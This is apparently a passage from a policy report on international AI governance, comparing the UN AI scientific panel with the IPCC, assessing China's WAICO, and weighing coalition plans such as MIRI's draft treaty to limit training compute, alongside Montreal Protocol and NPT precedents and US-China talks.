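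The IPCC's early history supports the idea that a modest body can lead to something stronger. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) recounts that the IPCC's founding mandate mentioned elements for a possible climate convention. States signed one in 1992, two years after the first assessment. But the IPCC itself gained no power over emissions. States made their commitments in separate treaties, and global emissions kept rising. An assessment can therefore help governments start negotiating, but it can't make them keep their commitments.

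The climate panel has also continued without its most powerful member. The United States missed an IPCC session for the first time in early 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*. A year later, 106 countries still attended the session in Bangkok. The IPCC spends only about $9 million a year. Its trust fund has shrunk by roughly 30 percent, partly because US funding stopped, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. IPCC chair Jim Skea expects to have enough money to finish the current reports but sees risks if funding falls further. Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026) describes openings for European countries and China to play larger roles.

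A body this cheap can survive the loss of a large donor if others step in. The AI panel's first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation. Their support spares the panel from depending on Washington, but Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. Oweke adds that four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology firms. A panel without industry experts would know less about frontier systems, so some conflict of interest is probably unavoidable, but the panel could give up private funding more easily than expertise.

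Government control has hurt the IPCC more than the American absence has. Member governments have argued about when to publish the next assessment since January 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. Some want all three main reports in 2028, in time for a review of progress under the Paris climate agreement, while others want to spread them over 2028 and 2029 (Bomzan, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, 2026). The October 2026 session in Addis Ababa ended without a decision. At a resumed session in December, members agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

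The AI panel avoids this problem because governments don't approve its text. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted some channel for governments to guide the panel, and rich countries refused. The drawback is that no government has endorsed the findings, so any state can ignore them. By contrast, a state that has approved an IPCC summary line by line will find it awkward to reject later.

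A panel that is independent of governments can still be cautious. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that the IPCC's need for consensus has exposed it to political pressure, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. They expected similar pressure on an AI equivalent, since frontier developers have reasons to play down risks. Ressa called the AI panel's report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because forty scientists who have to agree move toward the centre.

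The comparison is weakest on access to evidence. Climate scientists have much better access, as Bak-Coleman and others pointed out. The AI panel relies heavily on what developers publish about their own models, including safety documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants in the Brookings discussion complained that outsiders see little of how these companies manage risk internally. National and state laws could help without giving the UN any new power. California's SB 53, for example, requires public reporting on four categories of risk, and the panel can use whatever such laws make public. The quality of the UN's evidence would then depend partly on laws that the frontier states can repeal.

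## The view that an open organization hosted by China can work

The UN's panel and Dialogue give every state a voice, but they have no chips, models or training places to hand out. Supporters of WAICO think that most governments want access to AI more urgently than another discussion of its dangers, and that richer countries' clubs exclude them. On this view, an organization that admits any sovereign state and helps it use AI should attract members easily. Xi Jinping, China's president, told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI development should be "a symphony of international cooperation", not a solo by any one country, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

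The Global Partnership on AI, launched in 2020 by a group of mostly advanced economies, is a club of this kind. Its founders committed to human rights and shared democratic values, so a government that joins also makes a statement about its own political system. The Chinese diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said in 2025 that WAICO would take any willing government (Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*).

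Supporters also present WAICO as an answer to American export controls. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarizes the Chinese case as a choice between open models with shared development and controls on chips and model weights. China does have widely used open models to offer. According to The Next Web, users downloaded Alibaba's open Qwen models more than three billion times in six months, against 227 million downloads of Meta's Llama in 2026. Downloads are a crude measure because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, but the gap is very large.

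### From a declaration to a treaty

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a declaration that China issued at its Belt and Road Forum in October 2023. The declaration asked states to respect other countries' sovereignty when supplying them with AI, but created no organization. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI, development and sovereignty. A group of eighty countries and UN entities, co-chaired by China and Zambia, backed the resolution and promotes AI training and capacity-building (Basu, 2026, *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Carnegie Endowment).

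Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on July 26, 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai (China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025)). In a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan published the same day, China called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. The plan also covers safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. The proposal for WAICO had few practical details, and for most of the following year the organization had only a name, a host city and a statement of purpose.

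Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Guterres attended, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more states signed on July 30 and 31, and the agreement had 38 signatories by mid-August.

A signature alone does not usually bind a state to a treaty of this kind. China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6 (Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026)). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to do so and would now push to get the organization running (Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026)). Russia's government accepted the agreement by decree around November 18 (Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026)). So at least two of the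 38 had given formal consent by late November. The Next Web had reported in August that WAICO already had a secretariat in Shanghai, but the spokesman's remarks suggest that much was still not set up.

### What the agreement contains

The WAICO agreement sets out the organization's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision procedures and conditions of membership, according to ITHome's *总部设上海，世界人工智能合作组织未来将鼓励共建开源生态* (2026), which draws on Chinese state television. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that Article 5(1) provides for only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council takes decisions under Article 6(1), and the Secretariat carries them out. With only these two organs, WAICO has no scientific panel or tribunal of its own. The Council can also grant observer status, according to SESEC's *After the World Data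 Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.

Its main functions are to harmonize technical standards, make AI systems work with each other and support open-source software. That list comes from RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice by the telecommunications body of several post-Soviet states. ITHome gives three priorities for WAICO's early work:

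- training people, sharing technology and doing joint research, so that developing countries benefit from AI;
- matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and encouraging them to build open-source systems together;
- supporting the UN, including the Global Digital Compact.

The July summaries from the ministry and state television leave out the voting rule, the members' financial contributions, the number of ratifications needed for entry into force and the terms of withdrawal. These will affect the balance of power more than the stated aims. If the Council decides by consensus, any member can block a decision, whether it is China or Dominica. Under a simple majority with one vote each, twenty of the 38 members could outvote China, but they might hesitate to do so if the Council depended on Chinese money. A small state would worry less about Chinese dominance if it could leave quickly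 and without losing much.

The agreement puts the headquarters in Shanghai. Kazakov reports that the Russian foreign ministry has to notify the Chinese government of Russia's acceptance, which implies that China is the treaty's depositary, the state that keeps its official records. A depositary's work is mostly clerical, and the terms of a headquarters agreement would matter much more to members.

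### Who has joined and who has not

The first signatories included ten African and twelve Asian states, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. These add up to 28 rather than 29, apparently because the count leaves out China. Caixin Global and BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* name some of the African states, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists the eight states that signed at the end of July. The table accounts for 37 of the 38 members.

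| Region | First signatories (July 16) | Later signatories (July 30–31) |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 13, including China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | 10, including Cameroon, Ethiopia and South Africa | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

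At least five members belong to the G20: Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa. These reports do not name India, South Korea or any state in the G7 or the European Union as a member. The United States and the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, are not members.

By July 2026, dozens of developing countries had signed up to the Chinese-hosted organization, two months after Basu wrote that they had not backed the institutions China was proposing. But more than 150 UN members have not joined, and the membership is less than half the size of the looser group that China leads with Zambia, even when that group's UN entities are excluded. Many governments apparently like Chinese training but have yet to decide about a Chinese-hosted organization. Joining does not have to mean taking sides, since Kazakhstan also entered an American-led partnership in June (Kazakhstanskaya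 Pravda's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026)). However, The Next Web reports that US officials have drafted a letter discouraging "duplicative initiatives".

### A study of the gap WAICO fills

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) examined the supporters' claim that no existing body does what WAICO is meant to do. They finished their draft in June, a month before the signing. They used public documents to code fifteen international AI instruments and institutions by who may join, how much of an organization exists and which principles each emphasizes.

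Each group of principles scored 0, 0.5 or 1 for emphasis. The authors combined five of them into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means an instrument leans toward rights and safety, and a positive score means it leans toward sovereignty and development. Breadth of membership runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. Formalization runs from 0 to 5, with one point each for a budget, a secretariat, a published charter, decision-making rules and a settled list of members. The scores below are for WAICO and eight of the other fourteen.

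| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Breadth | Formalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
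| Council of Europe AI convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

The authors conclude that only WAICO and the 2023 declaration behind it combine universal membership with a focus on sovereignty and development. They also scored how strongly each instrument emphasizes closing the gap between rich and poor countries. Six of the seven other instruments got the top mark, while none of the eight Western and like-minded instruments did. This supports the complaint that closing the gap is not a priority for the clubs.

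However, UNESCO's recommendation is also open to all, also got the top mark for development, and is only half a point from the 2023 Initiative on orientation. Whether WAICO is the only one that is both open and oriented toward development therefore depends on where one draws the line. One could reply that UNESCO's recommendation is close to neutral, because the index adds three groups of principles and subtracts two, so an instrument that fully emphasized all five would score +1.0. For the same reason, WAICO's +2.0 is compatible with full marks for safety if rights scored zero, so the index can't settle whether WAICO neglects safety.

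Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they scored WAICO from a statement of intentions but some of its competitors from negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific. They also acknowledge that nobody has formally tested whether other coders would give the same scores, and that their fifteen cases come from a field of more than a hundred. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the fifth works in Brazil, which later became a founding member of WAICO. These affiliations are a reason to check the coding, which readers can do with the published data.

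They also made three predictions, which the signing has partly tested. They expected members to be mainly developing countries missing from Western-led bodies. This is what happened, though reports about whom China was inviting had made it fairly easy to predict. They expected no political condition for entry, and the official accounts mention none beyond the purposes of the UN Charter. Finally, they expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI. The overlap is small, but at least two states, Brazil and Serbia, belong to both.

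The formalization score is already out of date. WAICO now has a charter, a list of members, decision procedures and, at least on paper, a secretariat, but no budget yet. It would probably score 4, the same as the Global Partnership on AI.

### Host dominance

Basu's main objection is that China sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control. He expects China to use WAICO to form a common position among members and then take it to the UN. He also warns that Chinese training and equipment come with Chinese control. Huawei supplies important parts of the infrastructure that several countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America need for AI, and a Chinese language model might censor material about the right to protest wherever it runs.

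Chinese officials reply that WAICO is an independent organization whose members are equal sovereigns and decide by consultation. According to ITHome, members remain free to cooperate with anyone else. China already hosts one large multilateral organization, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing. Members have also started asking to host parts of WAICO. Caixin Global reports that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office for Central Asia.

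Members might not simply follow China. Basu himself notes that many developing countries use Chinese technology without accepting Chinese ideas about it, and that they also see value in human-rights safeguards. Agreeing on a position before a UN vote isn't sinister in itself, since the Group of 77 does it regularly. Guey and colleagues think this kind of coordination is WAICO's most likely role and call it "a caucus with an address".

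Money is a more serious worry. In Shanghai, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, new cooperation centres with regional blocs, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 nations. The training comes to about seven places a year for each member of the Group of 77, which is useful but hardly enough to change a country's position in AI. More importantly, these promises come from China, and if WAICO gets no comparable budget of its own, China will decide who receives help. Governments that come to rely on that help will risk losing it if they disagree with China.

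### Thin rules and little on safety

Chinese officials largely accept that WAICO's rules are thin. ITHome describes the organization as a platform for exchange and cooperation that will not place unnecessary constraints on members' AI development. This is part of the attraction for a government that has little AI to restrain. Guey and colleagues see WAICO as accepting weak norms in exchange for a wide membership.

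In 2025 Ma Zhaoxu said that WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines. Magliveras argues that it could adopt legally binding principles without negotiating another treaty, and that the UN would then find it difficult to exclude WAICO from its own discussions. Binding principles would be hard to reconcile with the promise of few constraints, so WAICO seems more likely to start with technical standards. These can be influential without being compulsory, because switching standards is expensive for a ministry that has built its systems around one.

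The supporters' case is weaker on safety. WAICO's purposes include safe and trustworthy AI, and "safety and controllability" is one of the Action Plan's six principles. But none of the three priorities involves testing frontier models or limiting what they can do. When Xi addressed safety in Shanghai, he talked mostly about what China would do at home, promising better laws, standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI controllable.

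Some governments want more from international cooperation. Tokayev warned in Shanghai that AI's capabilities are growing faster than people's collective ability to understand, assess and regulate them, and he called for an international platform for regulation (Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *Токаев призвал создать международную платформу по регулированию ИИ* (2026)). Guterres proposed that countries recognize each other's standards for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability. A body with WAICO's functions could work on this. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, instead asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power.

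These wishes can conflict. Open models are the most attractive thing China has to share, and they partly address the worry about dependence, since a country that has downloaded the weights can keep using them after a quarrel with Beijing. But for the same reason, nobody can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. An organization whose main functions include supporting open-source AI would find it hard to tell its largest member that a model should stay closed.

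### WAICO on the four tests

WAICO's formation has gone well so far. It went from a speech to a signed treaty in less than a year, and China and another major power have formally consented to the treaty. The process is not finished, because the treaty may need more ratifications to enter into force, and 36 signatories had not been reported as ratifying or accepting it by late November.

Whether participation is good enough depends on the task. To share technology, WAICO needs a rich supplier and states that want help, and it has both. If China's companies keep publishing strong models, the absence of the United States does limited damage. But WAICO could not share the most advanced American chips, and if only one of the two frontier states accepted limits on frontier models, the other would be free to race.

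WAICO has not had to make a difficult decision in public. The hardest would probably concern China itself, for example if members wanted a say in how China distributes training places, or criticized a Chinese company's model. If the Council could make such a decision against China's wishes, that would answer much of the objection about Chinese dominance.

Compliance is barely an issue yet, because officials have promised not to constrain members much. China's compliance would matter most, since it trains by far the most capable models of any member. But China would give up little by following guidelines that its own diplomats had helped to write, so its compliance will be seriously tested only when the Council asks it to give up something significant.

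## The view that a coalition should start and press others to join

WAICO attracts members by requiring little of them, but a fourth group of proposals would impose heavy obligations on members and use trade to make staying outside expensive. Most supporters of these proposals think superintelligence could kill everyone or leave one state in permanent control, so they don't want to wait for every government to agree. Governments that accept the danger would start the body and use economic pressure to bring in the rest. Most other proposals treat economic coercion only as a danger, while these would use it to build the body.

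### The middle-power agreement

The most ambitious plan of this kind starts without the United States or China. Its drafters argue that middle powers can't win a race to superintelligence and that none can stop the race alone. In the usual alternative, which they call the "Vassal's Wager", a middle power allies itself with Washington or Beijing and hopes that the winner will respect its sovereignty. Even if the winner does, the ally can't control whether the winner's AI is safe. They conclude that middle powers should act together to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence.

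The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Until then, a government could sign without having to impose sanctions, so it could show its willingness without provoking a superpower too early. The European Union and India together would just about reach both thresholds. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia have about 30 percent of world GDP but less than a tenth of the population, so a group of rich American allies would still need India or several other populous countries.

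Once the agreement was in force, members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If the United States stayed out, its AI companies would lose suppliers and customers in every member country.

States would face heavier penalties for crossing red lines on AI research outside an agreed inspection system, and the agreement would attach a response to each red line. Members would first tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cut the offender off from their economies. In the most extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. All members would act at once, so the offender would know what to expect and would have to spread any retaliation across the whole coalition.

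The drafters expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows. Eventually one superpower might see that it could isolate its rival by joining, and the rival would then have to join too. But they admit the plan depends on timing. A government that believes superintelligence is close, and that the winner takes everything, may accept enormous losses for a chance to win.

They also concede that Washington could pressure members one at a time. They suggest very heavy penalties for leaving, and they count on leaders being truly afraid of superintelligence. A small member could then face American threats if it stayed and the coalition's penalties if it left.

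### The MIRI draft

For its inspections, the middle-power plan refers to a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. That treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), starts with the two states that the middle-power plan leaves until later.

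| | Middle-power agreement | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts | States with 20 percent of world GDP and population | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| Who decides | Members respond together to agreed red lines | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, by consensus |
| Verification | A separate system, such as the one in the MIRI draft | A register of chips, inspectors at computing sites, interviews with researchers |
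| Trade with non-members | Controls on exports of AI hardware and software, limits on imports of AI services | A presumption against selling them AI chips or the machines that make chips |
| Last resort | Self-defence | Sabotage, seizure or military strikes |

Article IV of the draft bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for V3. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to give written approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Article V requires owners to use a declared and monitored facility for any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so a small undeclared group of chips would be a poor way to cheat.

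Article VIII also restricts research, because better methods would undermine the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that reaching a given level of ability takes a third as much computing each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations now would need fewer than 10²² after a little over four years, and a developer could train it without seeking permission.

Under Article X of the draft, a state must open a suspected site to inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory, where inspections matter most. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both governments all the information its technical body collects and by protecting their own intelligence gathering.

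Non-members would lose access to AI chips under Article VI, though they could still rent monitored computing in member states. Article XII lists trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans as steps that should normally precede any use of force. A member would gain little by leaving, since Article XV requires it to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips. MIRI also proposes inducements, including access to the coalition's computers and, for poorer countries, help with the cost of monitoring.

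Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the plan to the wartime alliance between the Western powers and the Soviet Union, rivals who worked together because they feared Nazi Germany more than each other. The comparison also shows a difficulty with economic pressure, since a government that already fears superintelligence needs little pressure to join, and one that doesn't may see the sanctions as an attempt to take away its lead.

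### Starting without sanctions

In a milder version of this view, the founders begin with useful work and let others join later. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Both were involved in the UN's advisory body on AI. They support the panel and the Dialogue but see them as the beginning of a process.

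They want committed states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies to start the agency without waiting for a universal treaty. The possible founders they name include Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states. The agency would help governments regulate AI, support common methods for testing models and reporting incidents, and give members a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. A network of national AI institutes already works on shared measurement methods, so the agency would not have to start from nothing.

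The United States and China would be "indispensable in the long run", but the founders would start without waiting for them. Chesterman and Hall think the main conflict is between governments and private companies, and that every government faces it, whatever its alliances. This shared problem makes later American or Chinese membership easier to imagine than it would be after a trade war, but it doesn't explain why either government would tell the agency about its companies' most sensitive models. The agency could work on standards and training without the two countries, but on frontier risks it would have the same shortage of evidence as the UN panel.

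### How trade limits worked in earlier treaties

The best-documented precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The original text of *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required parties to stop importing these chemicals from non-parties within a year after the Protocol took effect on January 1, 1989. Parties also had to list products containing the chemicals, as a step towards banning those products, and study a ban on goods made using the chemicals, such as electronics. The original export ban, due in 1993, applied only to parties that were developing countries. The amended text, also from UNEP, extends it to every party.

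OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) treats South Korea as perhaps the most important case. Korea could probably have made all the CFCs it needed, but it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the Protocol threatened its access to American and European markets. Korea joined on February 27, 1992, according to the International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*.

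*Achieving Objectives of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a set of country studies that Jha and Hoffmann collected for the UN's trade and development body, gives a more mixed picture. Trade played a key part in Thailand's decision to join the Montreal Protocol in 1989, because the country imported all its CFCs and exported electronics. The trade limits also mattered to Korea, but according to the study, its late joining suggests that they had less effect than is sometimes claimed. India joined mainly because it expected money and technology.

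Few developing countries joined before the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for them, and both India and China had made adequate funding a condition of joining. The OECD therefore considers it impossible to separate the effects of the trade limits and the fund. In a 1996 study, Duncan Brack concluded that the trade provisions had helped significantly to attract signatories. The evidence suggests that trade limits can bring in states that depend on members' markets, and that they work better alongside help with the costs.

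But the countries targeted were much weaker than today's frontier states. In 1986 the United States used 364,000 tons of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage they do. By the OECD's figures, South Korea used about 3 percent as much and India less than 1 percent. The United States, the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union had all joined before the import ban began. Nobody had to force the United States, the strongest economy, to join. It had proposed international controls itself, and it could comply fairly cheaply, since its largest producer, DuPont, had announced in 1986 that substitutes could be ready within five years.

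The Montreal Protocol could enter into force only after ratification by at least eleven states or regional organizations that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986. The OECD notes that the pressure to join grew as the market outside the Protocol shrank. The middle-power AI agreement could start with 20 percent of world GDP and no frontier AI company. With up to 80 percent of the world economy outside the coalition, its members might feel more isolated than the states they were trying to isolate.

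The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer to a case of trade limits putting pressure on a superpower. Its verification annex would bar members from trading an important group of chemicals, known as Schedule 2, with non-members from 2000. American chemical companies feared losing foreign customers and lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, which it did in April 1997, days before the Convention took effect. Their lobbying probably helped, but the United States had helped negotiate the Convention and had already decided to destroy most of its chemical weapons. It was therefore giving up much less than a frontier state would by stopping its most advanced AI work.

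The trade limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention have not brought in every country. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are still outside the Convention. Syria joined in 2013, after the United States threatened to attack it for using chemical weapons, so the threat of force explains its decision much better than lost trade does.

Article III(2) of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment made for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless inspections cover the material. Even a non-member could therefore buy either by accepting inspections. The treaty now has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues note that it is generally credited with keeping down the number of nuclear-armed states. Security guarantees and help with civilian nuclear power also gave governments reasons to join, so the credit doesn't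 belong to the trade limits alone.

Strong or determined states resisted. China and France, which already had nuclear weapons, joined only in 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons. North Korea left the treaty and kept its weapons despite UN sanctions, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge were not enough to stop it. MIRI cites North Korea as an example of how the world can deal with a state that defies such a norm, but the case is better evidence that sanctions can punish a poor and isolated country without changing its policy. The United States and China are richer and harder to isolate, and many of the states that would have to sanction them also depend on them.

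### Whether middle powers have enough leverage

Some middle powers control supplies that frontier AI companies need. The Netherlands has ASML, and Taiwan has TSMC. South Korea has SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the three companies that make most of the fast memory used in AI chips. If all three countries withheld supplies, American and Chinese companies would struggle to expand.

These places are also among the least able to defy Washington. The Netherlands relies on NATO, South Korea hosts American troops, and Taiwan needs American weapons and political support against China. The Dutch limits on ASML's exports, which followed American pressure, are a typical example of this influence. Taiwan might not be able to sign, since most states don't recognize it. The MIRI draft suggests that Taiwan could instead promise to follow the rules and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear material.

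The United States could also hurt a coalition faster than the coalition could hurt it. If ASML stopped selling machines, existing factories could keep running for some time, and chips already in data centres would last a few more years. American companies could suspend cloud accounts and access to models within hours, and coalition members also depend on Nvidia's chips. A coalition would need stockpiles and alternative suppliers before making its first threat.

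Import limits would be easier for a middle power to impose, because they require no chokepoint. But members would deprive their own hospitals, companies and researchers of the best models. This would not meet Fishman's condition that the state applying pressure should suffer much less than its target. Losing the European and Indian markets would hurt American companies, but it probably would not make the American government give up what it sees as a decisive military technology.

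Some writers therefore want middle powers to use their leverage differently. Forethought, a research organization that expects American companies to develop superintelligence, advises them to help the United States and to exploit its need for allies against China. The NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that old alliances and distrust of Beijing lead Western middle powers to align with Silicon Valley first. It still recommends that they encourage safety cooperation with both superpowers, and suggests they could join as many AI safety groupings as possible. Both approaches require less of an alliance than sanctions on the United States would.

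MIRI expects most countries with many advanced chips to join because they depend on trade and technology from the United States, China or both. That dependence is a good reason to think a coalition led by the two superpowers could press other countries to join, but also to doubt that those countries could press the superpowers. Middle powers are more likely to succeed if they ask for something smaller, such as safety tests for models sold in their markets, because a company could comply without its government giving up the AI race.

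### Rules for everyone and threats by one state

Even if the pressure worked, it could damage the body's legitimacy. International law does not normally bind a state to a treaty it hasn't accepted, and these plans would punish states for ignoring rules they had no part in making. A government that joined only to keep its supply of chips might also comply as little as it could. Under the MIRI draft, even members could have rules imposed on them. Article XIV lets the Executive Council change the treaty by consensus, so the United States and China could at first rewrite the obligations of every other member.

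Supporters reply that a published rule for all non-members differs from a threat by one government. A president who threatens a tariff because of a vote chooses the target and the rate, and can raise the rate later. Under the Montreal Protocol, every non-party faced the same conditions and knew them in advance. Article 4(8) also let a state trade with the parties without joining, if they found that it was meeting the Protocol's controls and had submitted data to prove it. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023), written for negotiations on a plastics treaty, describes this kind of exemption as a normal part of such rules.

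The distinction is sound, but a general rule can still be unfair. States with no chip industry could write a rule that costs them nothing, and rich states could set standards that poor ones can't afford to meet. The ozone treaty dealt with this by giving developing countries money and ten extra years to comply. The MIRI draft offers some help with costs, but it has no clear equivalent of Article 4(8). The draft would be easier to defend if it let any state that accepted the same inspections buy chips on the same terms as members.

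Powerful states can also win exceptions to a general rule. In 2008 the United States lobbied the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, to exempt India from the group's usual requirement for full inspections. The group agreed, although India had still not joined the NPT. If a coalition made similar exceptions for its most important trading partners, its rules would be hard to distinguish from ordinary power politics.

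The reply is weakest on the use of force. The Montreal Protocol let its parties refuse to trade with non-parties, but it did not authorize them to use force. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognizes self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that training an AI model is one. Article XII of the MIRI draft lets a single member attack a data centre if it has credible evidence, and the Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards. Since the Council works by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding that its own strike was unjustified.

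## The view that the United States and China must agree first

A coalition that leaves out both the United States and China would have to force at least one of them to join, and it probably couldn't. Supporters of a fifth view therefore argue that the two countries must strike a bargain before a global organization can form around it. American and Chinese companies do most frontier development. Neither government is likely to restrain its own companies for long while the other's carry on, so each can defeat a system of limits by staying out. Each can also retaliate against economic pressure, the United States by restricting chips and China by restricting rare earths.

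*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a bargain of this kind. Barnett works at MIRI, and his plan builds on the computing limits and inspections in MIRI's draft treaty. He thinks the United States and China could agree on such a system and then bring in their allies.

The argument that the United States and China must agree first applies to limits on frontier models, but not to every global body. States set up the UN panel and signed the WAICO agreement without any bargain between the two powers.

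### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that experts should meet. The White House sent technology and security officials. China's team came from its foreign and science ministries, its internet regulator and several other bodies. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. Neither side announced an agreement.

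Biden and Xi made the first shared commitment on November 16, 2024, when they met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to agree to, since neither government had said it wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and they didn't agree on a way to check it.

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Scholars at Fudan University (2026) were more positive, and thought the visit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. In July, Reuters reported that the two governments were planning an official AI dialogue. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media attributed the American interest to fear of losing the race, especially after so many countries had signed up with China in Shanghai. This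 explanation flatters China, but if it is even partly right, a rival organization can help start bilateral talks.

On September 20, trade negotiators Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during economic talks in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later, the two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

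Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be useful and would not require either side to reveal a model's weights. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

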